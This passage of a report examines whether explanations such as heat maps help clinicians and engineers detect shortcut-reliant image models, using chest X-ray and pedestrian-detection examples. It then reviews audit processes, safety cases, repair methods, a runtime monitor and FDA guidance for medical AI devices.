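With the biased model, clinicians who had heat maps did 2.3 points better than those who didn't, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps might have done slight harm or recovered more than half of the loss. The trial shows that clinicians can't count on heat maps for protection, but it doesn't rule out an effect.

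The heat maps did show signs of the bias. For the pneumonia bias, the researchers made the maps with a network trained to predict age, and one published example highlights the bones instead of the lungs. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in that patient, who didn't have it. Jabbour commented that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. The map has no label explaining that a highlighted collar bone means the model is using the patient's age, and a doctor who knows how coarse heat maps are could dismiss the highlight as imprecision.

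The clinicians also had little chance to notice a pattern because each saw only three biased predictions. Their task was to diagnose the patient, so the result is evidence about case review.

### Boxes, example images and wrong advice

Another randomised experiment, run in 2022, compared two types of explanation among 220 US physicians, 132 of them radiologists and the rest from internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays and then saw advice from a supposed AI tool, which was correct for six and wrong for two. Some physicians saw boxes around the important areas. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease next to the patient's, much like the explanations of a part-prototype network.

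| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with example X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The difference was statistically significant for correct advice but not for wrong advice. Each physician received only two wrong suggestions, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

The drop from the upper row to the lower one is much larger than any difference between the explanations. The researchers varied the advice at random, so the same X-ray appeared with correct advice for some physicians and wrong advice for others. On the two X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, physicians diagnosed it 95% of the time when the advice named it and 23% of the time when the advice was pneumonia. Accepting a machine's answer when one's own judgement should have prevailed is called automation bias. *Inequity in imaging*, a statement from a subcommittee of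 the European Society of Radiology, gives examples from mammograms and lung nodules in which incorrect AI also led radiologists to wrong decisions. The X-ray experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how much the wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy compared with working unaided.

Physicians shown boxes spent about 19 seconds on the advice, compared with about 23 for those shown example X-rays. They also agreed with the advice faster, whether it was right or wrong. Yet the type of explanation made no significant difference to how useful they rated the advice or how confident they felt. A hospital that chose between the two types by asking its doctors would probably miss the difference in speed.

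Radiologists drew the boxes and picked the example images to imitate a good system. No real model produced the advice, so there was no shortcut for the physicians to discover. The experiment measures how physicians respond to plausible explanations, which is useful for designing a workstation but provides little evidence about whether they can audit a model.

Some encouraging results have a similar limit. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, all the advice was correct, so the physicians had no errors to catch. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map, but the gain from adding the heat map was not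 statistically significant.

The explanation doctors like best may not be the one that exposes faults. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* reports interviews with radiologists who had used three types of explanation for a system's assessment of how far a cancer had spread. They trusted most the type that followed clinical reasoning. They found the second type, an abstract display, hard to interpret, but their confidence fell when it exposed errors in the system's overall decisions. The third type let them check individual lesions, but not how the system combined them into a stage. These findings are interview themes, not measured detection rates, but they fit the concern that a plausible explanation can reassure people too easily.

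### Telling right predictions from wrong ones

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested explanations on 950 people recruited online, in 19 studies of 50 people each. The studies used photographs of birds and everyday objects, and generally hid the category names so that participants had to use the explanations instead of their own knowledge.

In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. The table gives the share of bird predictions they believed. BagNet, the only new method here, adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

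| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model was right | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Model was wrong | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |

People believed most of the wrong predictions too. In a harder task, they saw four possible answers, each with its own explanation, and were asked to pick the correct one. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they picked correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right, but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked instead which answer the model had chosen, they identified it in 53.6% of the cases where the model was wrong. The maps therefore helped people tell which answer the model favoured, but gave them almost no help in judging whether that answer was correct.

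*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE grouped the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, which isn't how these networks reach an answer. The criticism is fair for the prototype results but doesn't apply to the heat maps. Kim and colleagues themselves say an ideal test would use experts in a realistic setting.

HIVE also tested whether participants could tell correct predictions from incorrect ones, whereas an auditor needs to know whether the model relies on the right features. A participant who judged every prediction perfectly would still accept the drain model's 890 correct answers.

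### Asking people to judge the whole model

Two experiments more closely resembled an audit. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. Participants saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and heat maps, then rated whether they would recommend selling the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One version of the model relied on the background of the photographs.

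| Heat-map method | Median rating, normal model | Median rating, background model |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 3 | 3 |

With two of the methods, participants rated the faulty model lower, and most said the maps highlighted something they hadn't expected. But the ratings varied widely, and some people still recommended the model. Participants were firmer in rejecting a model trained on wrong labels, giving it median ratings of 1 or 2, and said they judged it mainly by its predictions. That strategy works for a model that makes obvious mistakes, but it can miss one that uses a shortcut to make correct predictions.

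In their 2022 study of planted cues, Adebayo and colleagues also tested whether telling people about possible shortcuts would help them spot a faulty model. They recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, and warned a randomly chosen half or so of the whole group. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a list of the most influential training images, or only the predictions, and then rated whether a dog-breed classifier was ready for use.

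TCAV helped people detect the shortcut only when they had the hint and the cue was visible. None of the other explanations helped, with or without the hint. A tester who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can use TCAV to get a single score for "tag". With a heat map, the tester has to find the right images and judge the colours by eye.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective even for unknown shortcuts, and proposes a measure of how well an explanation method can reveal them. The measure concerns whether the explanations contain the necessary information. People may still fail to use that information, as the quality testers partly did.

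### What helped

Knowing which shortcuts a model might use has the best experimental support, although it helped only in combination with TCAV. An audit team could list possible shortcuts, such as drains, side markers, scanner type and patient position, before looking at any explanations. A radiologist who knows how the hospital takes its X-rays will produce a better list than someone who knows only the network.

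Comparing many cases should also help. In a hypothetical example, heat maps highlight the shoulders on 5% of X-rays for a sound model and on 20% for a model that relies on the patient's position. Four out of five maps from the faulty model look normal, so a doctor reviewing one case will usually see nothing wrong. An auditor with 100 independent X-rays would expect shoulder highlights on about 5 maps from the sound model and 20 from the faulty one. If the auditor rejected any model with more than 10, they would reject the sound model about 1% of the time and pass the faulty one less than 1% of the time.

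An auditor will count how many heat maps highlight the shoulders only if they think to check for shoulders. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* describes methods that group similar heat maps and show the groups to a person, who may notice a pattern they hadn't thought to check for. Looking at more maps won't help if the cue, such as blur, doesn't show up in them.

People can also compare versions of the same image. In the driving experiment with a faulty right-turn classifier, 13 of the 20 people who saw edited copies mentioned the left side, while none of the 20 who saw only the originals did.

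The evidence on time and training is weaker. The dermatologists had hours and the physicians used seconds, but their tasks and materials also differed, so time alone can't explain the results. *The Impact of Expectation Management and Model Transparency on Radiologists' Trust* compares two introductory tutorials for radiologists who assess lung nodules with a model. Its hypotheses about explanations concern understanding, trust and use of the recommendations, so it studies how radiologists review cases. It is still an open question whether a course on the shortcuts models learn would make radiologists better auditors.

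### Radiologists and engineers as auditors

Radiologists have helped search for shortcuts, but have seldom been the subjects of an experiment. In one COVID-19 study, for example, radiologists judged the heat maps, according to the survey of shortcuts. *Mask of truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2024) tested whether networks could still classify chest X-rays with the clinically relevant parts covered, and had one radiology resident read masked X-rays too. The comparison is useful because a model that finds a disease where a trained reader can't may be using something other than signs of the disease. But one reader's results can't show how well radiologists in general would detect a faulty model, and the resident read X-rays, not explanations.

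There is even less research on perception engineers. *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging* (2019) presents a tool that uses computer-generated scenes to find rules for when a vehicle's object detector fails. For example, a rule might be that the detector misses cars of a certain colour on a certain part of the road. The paper evaluates the rules but not whether they help engineers fix more faults. *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes tools that reconstruct failures step by step, including a crash by an autonomous race car. It calls explanations a key step in debugging because they improve developers' understanding. This is plausible, but the results with doctors are a reason to measure whether explanations help engineers.

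No known experiment has had engineers debug a pedestrian detector with and without explanations, or had a sizeable group of radiologists look for a planted shortcut. Such an experiment wouldn't need new technology. Researchers could train ten versions of a model that detects collapsed lungs, five of which rely on chest drains, and ask each radiologist to pass or reject several of them. All the radiologists would get the same X-rays, predictions and list of errors, and a random half would also get heat maps. The number of sound models they reject would matter as much as the number of faulty ones they catch, because a radiologist who distrusts every odd-looking map could catch every faulty model by rejecting all the models.

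## What would a complete verification argument contain?

Explanations have not reliably helped doctors or testers spot a faulty model. A hospital or carmaker might therefore ask whether to examine a model's features at all or just measure how often it is right.

### Can outcome tests do the job alone?

*The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam, 2021) argues that explanations of single predictions are too unreliable to protect patients. It recommends that developers instead validate models rigorously, both where the training data came from and elsewhere. Similarly, doctors already prescribe some drugs because trials showed that they work, although nobody fully understands how. The paper still supports using explanations in development and audits, where people study a model's general behaviour.

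An outcome test covers only the cases someone chose to put in it. The drain model would fail on untreated patients, for example, but the failure would show up only if someone tested them separately. A good result can also go out of date, because a shortcut works only while the correlation behind it lasts, and a new scanner or a change in treatment can end that correlation. For vehicles, the dangerous combinations are also rare. A fleet might drive for months before meeting enough people on unlit roads away from crosswalks to measure a miss rate, while an engineer can stage a thousand such crossings in a simulator.

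Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, take a similar view of driving perception. They include a lack of explainability in their risk assessment because it can hide failure modes from the people validating a system, though they don't consider it directly hazardous.

Rudin also distrusts explanations of opaque models, but she concludes that developers should use an interpretable model wherever one performs as well. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), she points out that an explanation matching a network perfectly would be the network itself, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. She also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate.

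That argument is strong for a model that adds up ten blood results, because a doctor can follow the whole calculation. It is weaker for image models, because part-prototype networks and concept bottleneck models still need edit tests to show what their readable scores depend on.

Most of the evidence in a verification argument should come from outcome tests. Edit tests should cover shortcuts that work in every available test set and situations too rare to collect. Explanations can help the tester decide what to edit.

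### The medical algorithmic audit

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes how a hospital and a developer can look for a model's errors together. Ghassemi and Oakden-Rayner are among its authors, so their case for outcome testing evidently involves more than an average score. The audit has six steps:

1. **Scoping.** The auditors write down what the system is for, who will use it and what harm its errors could do.
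2. **Mapping.** They trace the path from the scanner to the treatment decision, list what could go wrong at each point and rank the risks.
3. **Collecting artefacts.** They gather the model, its documentation, earlier test results and suitable test data.
4. **Testing.** They look through errors for patterns, compare subgroups of patients, and deliberately alter inputs to provoke failures.
5. **Reflection.** They decide what to do about each risk. The developer might retrain the model, or the hospital might restrict its use.
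6. **After the audit.** They write a report, monitor the system and plan the next audit.

In the second step of the audit, someone tracing the path of a patient with a collapsed lung should notice that many of the X-rays are taken after treatment, and suspect that the model relies on chest drains. If nobody notices, the error review in the fourth step may reveal the problem, which is how a radiologist found the drains in the NIH images. The audit organises the search for such problems, but the hospital still has to decide what result would be good enough.

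### AMLAS

A safety case is a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, provide a process and reusable argument patterns for the machine-learning part of one. Their method, from the University of York, has six stages:

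1. **Scope.** Engineers start from the safety requirements for the whole vehicle and decide which ones the machine-learning component must help meet.
2. **Requirements.** They turn these into specific requirements for the component, such as a maximum miss rate.
3. **Data.** They specify what the images must contain and prepare separate sets for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning.** They train the model and check it on the internal test set.
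5. **Verification.** They test it on data that had no influence on training.
6. **Deployment.** They install it in the full system and test that system in its intended conditions.

Each stage ends with a written argument that its evidence is sufficient. A complete application produces 34 artefacts, including data sets, test logs and the arguments.

According to *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023), AMLAS always bases its safety requirements on performance and robustness. It has no separate category for which features a model relies on, but a requirement about reliance can fit under robustness if it is written in terms of variation in the input. An example is "The detector must find a person equally early with and without a crosswalk." A team has to think of adding such a requirement itself.

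### What SMIRK argues and leaves out

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies all six stages to a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. The system's operational design domain (the conditions in which it is meant to work) is deliberately simple. It covers a rural single-lane road between green fields, in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

The team generated its images from eight human figures, each moving through 616 scenarios, and from five basic shapes such as cones and cubes. They developed the detector with three of the figures. Engineers who had not worked on the detector then verified it on 208,884 images, using three other figures: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker.

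SMIRK also has a "safety cage" to prevent it from braking for objects that aren't people. This includes an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to rebuild it. The autoencoder rebuilds familiar images well, so a large error marks an image as unfamiliar, and SMIRK then doesn't brake. The verification results include both versions:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With safety cage |
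|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 m | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses | At most 1% as first written, 3% in the results | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector alone produced too many false detections, so the argument depends on the safety cage. For the last row, the written requirement is success in 99% of sequences, but the results use a limit of 3% failures. The complete system passes this looser limit but fails the original one.

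The overall miss rate also obscures large differences between the three figures. They appear in nearly equal numbers, but the cage added 13 misses for the businesswoman, 203 for the child and 2,546 for the construction worker, all within 50 metres. The autoencoder had learned from figures in casual and business clothes, so it may have treated work clothes as unfamiliar. The overall rate of 3.2% is comfortably within the limit, even though most of the extra misses were of construction workers, who are among the people most likely to be standing on a road.

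In 25 simulated runs with a pedestrian, SMIRK braked every time and avoided 23 collisions. In the other two runs, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres ahead. SMIRK never braked in the 13 runs with basic shapes.

None of this shows that the detector relies on human features. The simulated world is so empty that the detector could do well by reporting almost anything that isn't road, grass or sky. The team found that the detector needed training images with cylinders to tell people from basic shapes, and it still sometimes responded to cones and pyramids. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* acknowledges that its negative examples are limited and that how to specify better ones is an open question. Engineers could easily produce the missing evidence in a simulator by putting posts, signs and animals beside the road, changing the ground and the pedestrians' clothing one at a time, and measuring whether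 detection changes.

### Two arguments written out

One invented system moves X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung to the top of a radiologist's queue. A second invented system detects pedestrians for an emergency brake in a car with a human driver. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| | Collapsed-lung triage | Pedestrian detection |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The model finds untreated collapsed lungs in adults, and a drain alone doesn't change whether it flags an X-ray | The detector finds visible people within 40 m in city traffic, with or without a crosswalk |
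| Suspected shortcuts | Drains, heart monitor leads, portable scanners, hospital tokens | Stripes, crossing signs, traffic lights, lowered kerbs |
| Outside-data test | 300 untreated cases and 3,000 X-rays without a collapsed lung, from three new hospitals | 3,000 people on crosswalks and 3,000 elsewhere, from new cities |
| Edit test | Remove the drain from 370 X-rays and add one to 370 others | Replay 300 simulated scenes with and without stripes, and repeat 20 on a test track |
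| Acceptance threshold | At least 85% of untreated cases found, at most 10% false alarms, flag changes in under 1% of edits | Miss rate at most 1 point higher away from crosswalks, delays over 0.2 seconds in under 1% of pairs |
| Remaining doubt | Very small collapses, unfamiliar equipment, unlisted cues | Differences between simulated and real roads, unlisted cues |
| Monitoring after release | Count the untreated cases that the model missed | Review cases where radar tracked a person before the camera did |

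The triage test needs both accuracy limits because a model that flagged every X-ray would find every collapsed lung, and no edit would change its answer. The model would have to find about 268 of the 300 untreated cases, or 89%, to establish with 95% confidence that its true detection rate for such cases is at least 85%.

The tester both removes and adds drains, because removing a drain shouldn't clear a justified flag and adding one shouldn't create an unjustified flag. A radiologist checks that each edit worked, and the tester compares it with a sham edit. A 1% bound on flag changes in one direction would take 300 pairs with no change, but bounding both directions at once takes about 370 such pairs for each.

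The outside-data and edit tests also cover some of each other's gaps. Editing software might erase a drain but leave a dressing or trapped air under the skin, and the model could respond to those instead. Untreated patients have no traces of chest-drain treatment, so a model that needed those traces would do badly in the outside-data test.

After release, the radiologist still reads every X-ray, so the hospital soon learns about most misses. It could investigate whenever the model misses 7 or more of 30 consecutive untreated cases. At a miss rate of 10%, about 3% of batches would trigger a false alarm. If the rate rose to 30%, the rule would detect the increase in 84% of batches. The hospital should also retest the model after buying a scanner or changing the type of drain.

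A crosswalk may raise the pedestrian detector's confidence, but the detector must also find people where there is no crosswalk. In the outside data, the tester counts people instead of video frames and compares those at crosswalks with those elsewhere, matching the two groups for distance, light and how much of each person is visible. Without this matching, people stepping out between parked cars could make the detector appear to depend on crosswalks. With a miss rate of around 2% and 3,000 people per group, the difference in miss rates has an uncertainty of about 0.7 percentage points either way, so the measured difference would have to be below about 0.3 points to support the 1-point limit.

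In the simulated scenes, a car moving at 50 kilometres per hour travels 2.8 metres further before braking if detection is delayed by 0.2 seconds. The engineers should also add stripes to empty roads, because a detector that falsely detects a person could make the car brake unnecessarily. The SMIRK team considered that hazard harder to control than a missed pedestrian, because a driver can brake for a person but can't counteract sudden automatic braking.

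Passing these tests wouldn't show that the whole car is safe for people crossing elsewhere. The Uber vehicle in Tempe detected the woman seconds before it hit her. The engineers should therefore repeat the scenes with the full software controlling the car and count collisions, as in the last stage of AMLAS.

Nobody reviews every frame after release, so the carmaker needs another way to find misses. The car could save a clip whenever radar tracks a person-sized object for half a second before the camera detector reports it. Reviewers could then compare how often this happens on and off crosswalks, although the clips wouldn't include people both sensors missed.

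### Who has the necessary access?

A hospital can run the two main tests on a commercial model without seeing inside it, but other steps need the developer's help:

| Step | What the tester needs | Who can supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside-data and subgroup tests | Model outputs and correct labels | Hospital, carmaker or independent laboratory |
| Edit tests | Model outputs for altered images | Anyone whose licence allows it, or the developer |
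| Search for shortcuts in the data | Training data or detailed counts | Developer |
| Concept ranking and gradient maps | Weights | Developer, or an auditor under a confidentiality agreement |
| Repair | Weights and usually training data | Developer |
| Monitoring | Outputs and later outcomes | Hospital or carmaker |

A buyer can use the contract to ask for more disclosure than the law requires. For example, a hospital could ask for a table of how many training images with and without a collapsed lung showed a chest drain. The developer could provide this without sharing patient images, and if the imbalance were strong, the hospital would know to test first whether the model relies on drains. It would also be useful for the hospital to know if the developer never recorded drains.

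Outside testers have a harder time with cars because they usually observe only whether the car brakes. If it doesn't, they can't tell whether the detector missed a person or later software didn't act on the detection. They need the detector's bounding boxes and confidence scores, which the manufacturer has to make available.

### Repair, then a fresh test

If the triage model fails because it relies on drains, the developer can retrain it on data where drains no longer predict the diagnosis. The simplest method is rebalancing, which means training more often on rare combinations, such as collapsed lungs without drains. Another method is to divide the network's internal numbers into one group for the disease and one for the shortcut, and penalize any statistical dependence between the groups during training.

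Müller and Berens compared such repairs on chest X-rays, with sex as the shortcut for detecting fluid around the lungs. In training, sex and diagnosis matched in 95% of images. They tested each model on the original test set, on a balanced set where sex didn't predict the diagnosis, and on an inverted set where the training pattern was reversed. They also measured how accurately sex could be read from the numbers used for the diagnosis, where guessing gives 50%:

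| Repair | AUROC, original test | AUROC, inverted test | Sex read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% |
| Training against a network that predicts sex | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% |
| Penalty on distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% |
| The same penalty with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% |
| Penalty on mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% |

Distance correlation and mutual information both measure dependence. Penalizing distance correlation did little alone but worked well with rebalancing, and this combination gave the most consistent results across the study's three data sets. On the X-rays, it also trained in about 3 minutes, compared with 52 for the mutual information method.

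The unrepaired model scored 0.79 on the balanced set too, so removing the correlation from the test data didn't expose the problem. The developer of the triage model should therefore include an inverted test, in which most collapsed lungs have no drain and most drains belong to patients whose lungs have re-expanded. A model that relied only on drains would get nearly every image wrong.

Rebalancing alone did almost as well on the inverted test as the best methods, although the patient's sex remained fairly easy to predict from the model's internal representation. Müller and Berens regard the best methods' cleaner separation as an advantage. The inverted test matters more for deciding whether to accept a model, because a model can encode a patient's sex without relying on it.

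The study addressed one known shortcut at a time, and Müller and Berens warn that a model may switch to another cue once developers suppress the first. A repaired triage model therefore has to be retested against the whole list, including leads, scanners and tokens, and on new patients. If the developer adjusts the model until it passes on the same 370 pairs, those pairs no longer support the 1% bound because they were used in development. An independent laboratory could keep several unopened test sets and use a new one after each repair.

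If the repair fails, the buyer can restrict the model's use or reject it. Restricting the drain model wouldn't help, because the hospital needs it for the patients it misses. A detector that fails only at night could still be useful by day if the car can reliably detect when to switch it off.

### A monitor that runs in the car

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, built a runtime monitor to recognise conditions in which an object detector may miss objects. They ran an existing detector on labelled street images and recorded whether it missed anything, along with the weather, type of street, time of day and measures of image quality such as brightness and contrast. An algorithm then grouped similar conditions and gave each group a readable rule for whether to expect misses.

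The method formed ten groups from 6,127 images and marked two as unreliable. One of these two consisted of dim, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. The researchers listed both groups as exclusions in the description of the operational design domain, where an engineer can read and question them.

They also used the other eight groups in a safety argument about hitting a stopped car. Even in these conditions, they put the rate of misses at about 23% per frame. They assumed that the car meets a stopped car every 500 metres, which gives a probability of 0.0022 per frame, and that every miss causes a crash:

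0.23 × 0.0022 × 1 ≈ 0.0005 crashes per frame

At ten frames per second, that is a crash about every three minutes. The assumption is extremely pessimistic, since the example system keeps tracking an object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. The calculation shows how to connect a detector's errors to a crash rate, but its result couldn't support a claim that the car is safe.

The monitor was also poor at catching errors. The detector missed something in about 41% of the images used for the comparison, and the monitor flagged only about 4% of those. A monitor that raised alarms at random flagged about half of them. The researchers' monitor caught none of the misses they counted as hazardous, although there were probably only about a dozen. The paper's own tables show that its monitor increased safety the least of those compared, although the paper claims it did better than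 the others.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that their monitor had little safety left to add because they had already excluded the unreliable conditions. That is hard to accept given the random monitor's result, since many misses were left to catch. Their monitor did raise far fewer false alarms, on 1.4% of images compared with 24% for the random one. That matters because drivers will not tolerate a system that keeps switching itself off.

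The monitor tracks operating conditions and has no information about which features the detector relies on, but it could still help with a known weakness. If engineers added "crosswalk visible" to the recorded conditions, the algorithm might learn that misses are common at dusk on streets without a crosswalk. The car could then slow down or alert the driver in those conditions, but only if the monitor caught far more of the misses than it did in this test.

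## What do medical device regulators ask for?

Medical device regulators mostly ask for evidence that a device performs well, including in different groups of patients, along with clear information for users and a way to detect problems after release. The main US and EU texts on AI in medical devices don't require manufacturers to prove which image features a model relies on. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to asking about this. Its draft guidance describes shortcuts accurately, but recommends handling them mainly through better data and subgroup results.

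### What is binding in the United States

US manufacturers must follow statutes and regulations. FDA guidance only describes the agency's current thinking about those requirements, so a manufacturer can take a different approach if it still satisfies the law.

Most imaging software reaches the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This comparison can miss a shortcut that both products use. Suppose 80% of the collapsed lungs in a test set have chest drains, and an older product finds only those because it relies on the drains. A new model that also relies on drains would find the same 80% and look equivalent.

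A new type of device with low or moderate risk can use the FDA's De Novo route. The FDA may then set special controls, which are binding requirements for every later device of that type. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists a final order that sets special controls for software that analyses images from a swallowed camera. These controls address risks such as algorithm failure and false positives. Under controls like these, a model's reliance on the wrong features matters when it causes such errors.

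The riskiest devices need premarket approval, for which the manufacturer must give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective.

The most detailed US text on AI devices is FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), which covers submissions by all these routes. The FDA issued it as a draft in January 2025, and it was still a draft in October 2026. It won't be binding even when final. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* (FDA) had put it on the second-tier list, but *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that the agency had made finishing it a top priority for fiscal 2027.

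### How the FDA describes shortcuts

The FDA's draft guidance says that a model can learn image features that are specific to certain scanners, clinics or patient groups and have little to do with anatomy or disease. Its examples include a dataset in which the same instrument took the images of all the diseased patients and one in which the photographs of melanomas include a ruler. The FDA warns that such a model's predictions can seem accurate but depend on irrelevant characteristics, and that this is particularly hard to detect if the test data contain the same confounders.

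To help its reviewers understand a model, the agency recommends that manufacturers describe the inputs, outputs, architecture, features, feature selection and training. The description should be detailed enough for a competent AI practitioner to build an equivalent model.

This works well when the developer chose the features. But the developer of a deep network could describe every layer and training setting well enough for a competent practitioner to build an equivalent network, without either knowing that it responds to chest drains.

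FDA reviewers can ask for more information about any submission, so a reviewer who suspected that a model relied on drains could ask for an edit test, but the draft doesn't make this a routine step. If a manufacturer uses generated X-rays as evidence, the draft recommends explaining how they were made and why they suit the purpose. A sham edit and an expert's check of the edited images would help with that explanation.

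### Would the recommended tests expose the drain model?

The draft recommends several kinds of performance evidence. The table applies them to the invented model that responds only to drains:

| Recommended evidence | Would it expose the drain model? |
|---|---|
| Test data from other sites, for example at least three in different parts of the US | No, if all the hospitals treat collapsed lungs with drains |
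| Results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, site and equipment | Probably not |
| Results by disease variables and other confounding factors | Yes, if someone thinks to include treatment |
| Repeated tests with shifted, rotated, dimmed or noisy images | No, because the drain usually stays visible |
| A study of radiologists working with and without the model | Only if it includes enough untreated patients and counts them separately |
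| Monitoring after release | Yes, but only after the model has missed patients |

The third row offers the best chance of finding the problem before release. The FDA says the intended use should determine the subgroups. The triage software is meant for untreated patients, so a reviewer could reasonably insist on separate results for them. The draft also recommends assessing how well the model handles foreseeable changes in its inputs and conditions of use, and an X-ray without a drain is foreseeable. A manufacturer that follows only the standard list of demographic groups, sites and scanners could still miss the problem.

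Subgroups can also be too small to show that a model relies partly on the wrong feature. Unless a manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the draft asks only for a reasonable number of patients in it, rather than enough for a firm statistical conclusion. If a study includes 12 untreated patients and the model misses the condition in all of them, the failure is obvious. But if the model relies on drains only partly and detects the condition in 9 of the 12, the 95% interval for its true detection rate runs from about 43% to 95%, which is too wide to tell whether it works well for these patients.

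The FDA is stricter about the main result. It asks manufacturers to set the acceptance criteria in advance and usually to judge the result by its 95% confidence interval, because a single estimate doesn't show the uncertainty. They should also keep the test data away from the developers and account for repeated observations of the same patient. These rules also suit an edit test.

The draft also warns that some devices reject images their software considers low quality, and that those images may show the hardest cases. For example, a device might receive images of 200 sick patients, reject 30 and find the disease in 160 of the other 170. Its detection rate would be 94% if the rejected patients were left out, but only 80% if they were all counted as missed. The FDA recommends reporting both the share of rejected images and the worst-case detection rate. Someone testing edited X-rays should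 do the same for failed edits.

For software that helps radiologists make decisions, the main evidence is usually a reader study, which compares radiologists' performance with and without the software. This can reveal harm that a test of the model alone would miss. For example, the drain model's "not collapsed" output might lead a radiologist to miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient. But if most of the collapsed lungs in the study have drains, the average result could fail to show this harm.

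### Explanations shown to doctors

If a device includes heat maps, the FDA recommends in its draft guidance that the manufacturer describe them in the submission and explain them in the labelling. The FDA doesn't ask manufacturers to provide heat maps.

The draft guidance also warns that explanations can significantly mislead users if the manufacturer hasn't designed and validated them well for those users. It lets the manufacturer choose the test, so a company might ask radiologists whether its heat maps are clear and useful, which would measure plausibility, without checking whether the maps are faithful. Lago and colleagues at the FDA recommend scoring the two separately, and the final guidance would be stronger if it included their distinction.

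The draft accepts that nobody may be able to explain a deep network fully enough for users to understand the basis of its recommendations. Doctors may then be unable to verify an answer on their own, so the draft focuses on whether users can find, understand and correctly apply the information they need. This ability deserves testing because clinicians in the trial by Jabbour and colleagues still accepted biased predictions when a heat map highlighted the wrong part of the body.

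According to the draft, telling users about a significant clinical risk may not control it adequately. A label saying "may miss collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain" would be accurate, but the triage product would still miss patients it was meant to find.

### Changes and monitoring after release

A manufacturer that discovers a shortcut will probably want to retrain its model. US law allows the FDA to approve certain changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. In its August 2025 guidance, the agency recommends that a plan include a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The guidance is non-binding, but a manufacturer that wants to make changes under an authorised plan has to follow that plan. Changes outside the plan may need a new submission.

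Such a plan could include a check for reliance on shortcuts. For example, the protocol for the triage model could require a new set of untreated cases and a new edit test each time the developer retrains it. A plan that measured only average accuracy could allow an update that improved the average but made the model rely on the shortcut again.

The FDA generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan for a 510(k) submission unless a special control for that type of device does. It may create such a control when it authorises a new device type. It may also require a plan as a condition of premarket approval. All manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions.

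Compulsory reports are a poor way to discover a shortcut. A radiologist who notices a collapsed lung that the software missed may treat the patient without reporting the miss. Each miss looks like an ordinary error, and the pattern is visible only if someone records whether the missed patients had chest drains. The draft describes better monitoring plans, which would track changes in patients, images and users' behaviour as well as the device's performance.

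### Why image software remains a device

Some software that supports medical decisions isn't legally a device. Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents* lists the statute's conditions for this exemption, one of which is that the software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image. Software that looks for collapsed lungs on X-rays therefore doesn't qualify, however well it explains its answers.

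The FDA updated its guidance on decision-support software in January 2026. Mondaq gives the example of software that takes a radiologist's written findings and drafts a summary with a recommended diagnosis for the radiologist to review. Under the guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against such software if it meets the other conditions. This leniency doesn't apply if the software also analyses the image to produce the findings.

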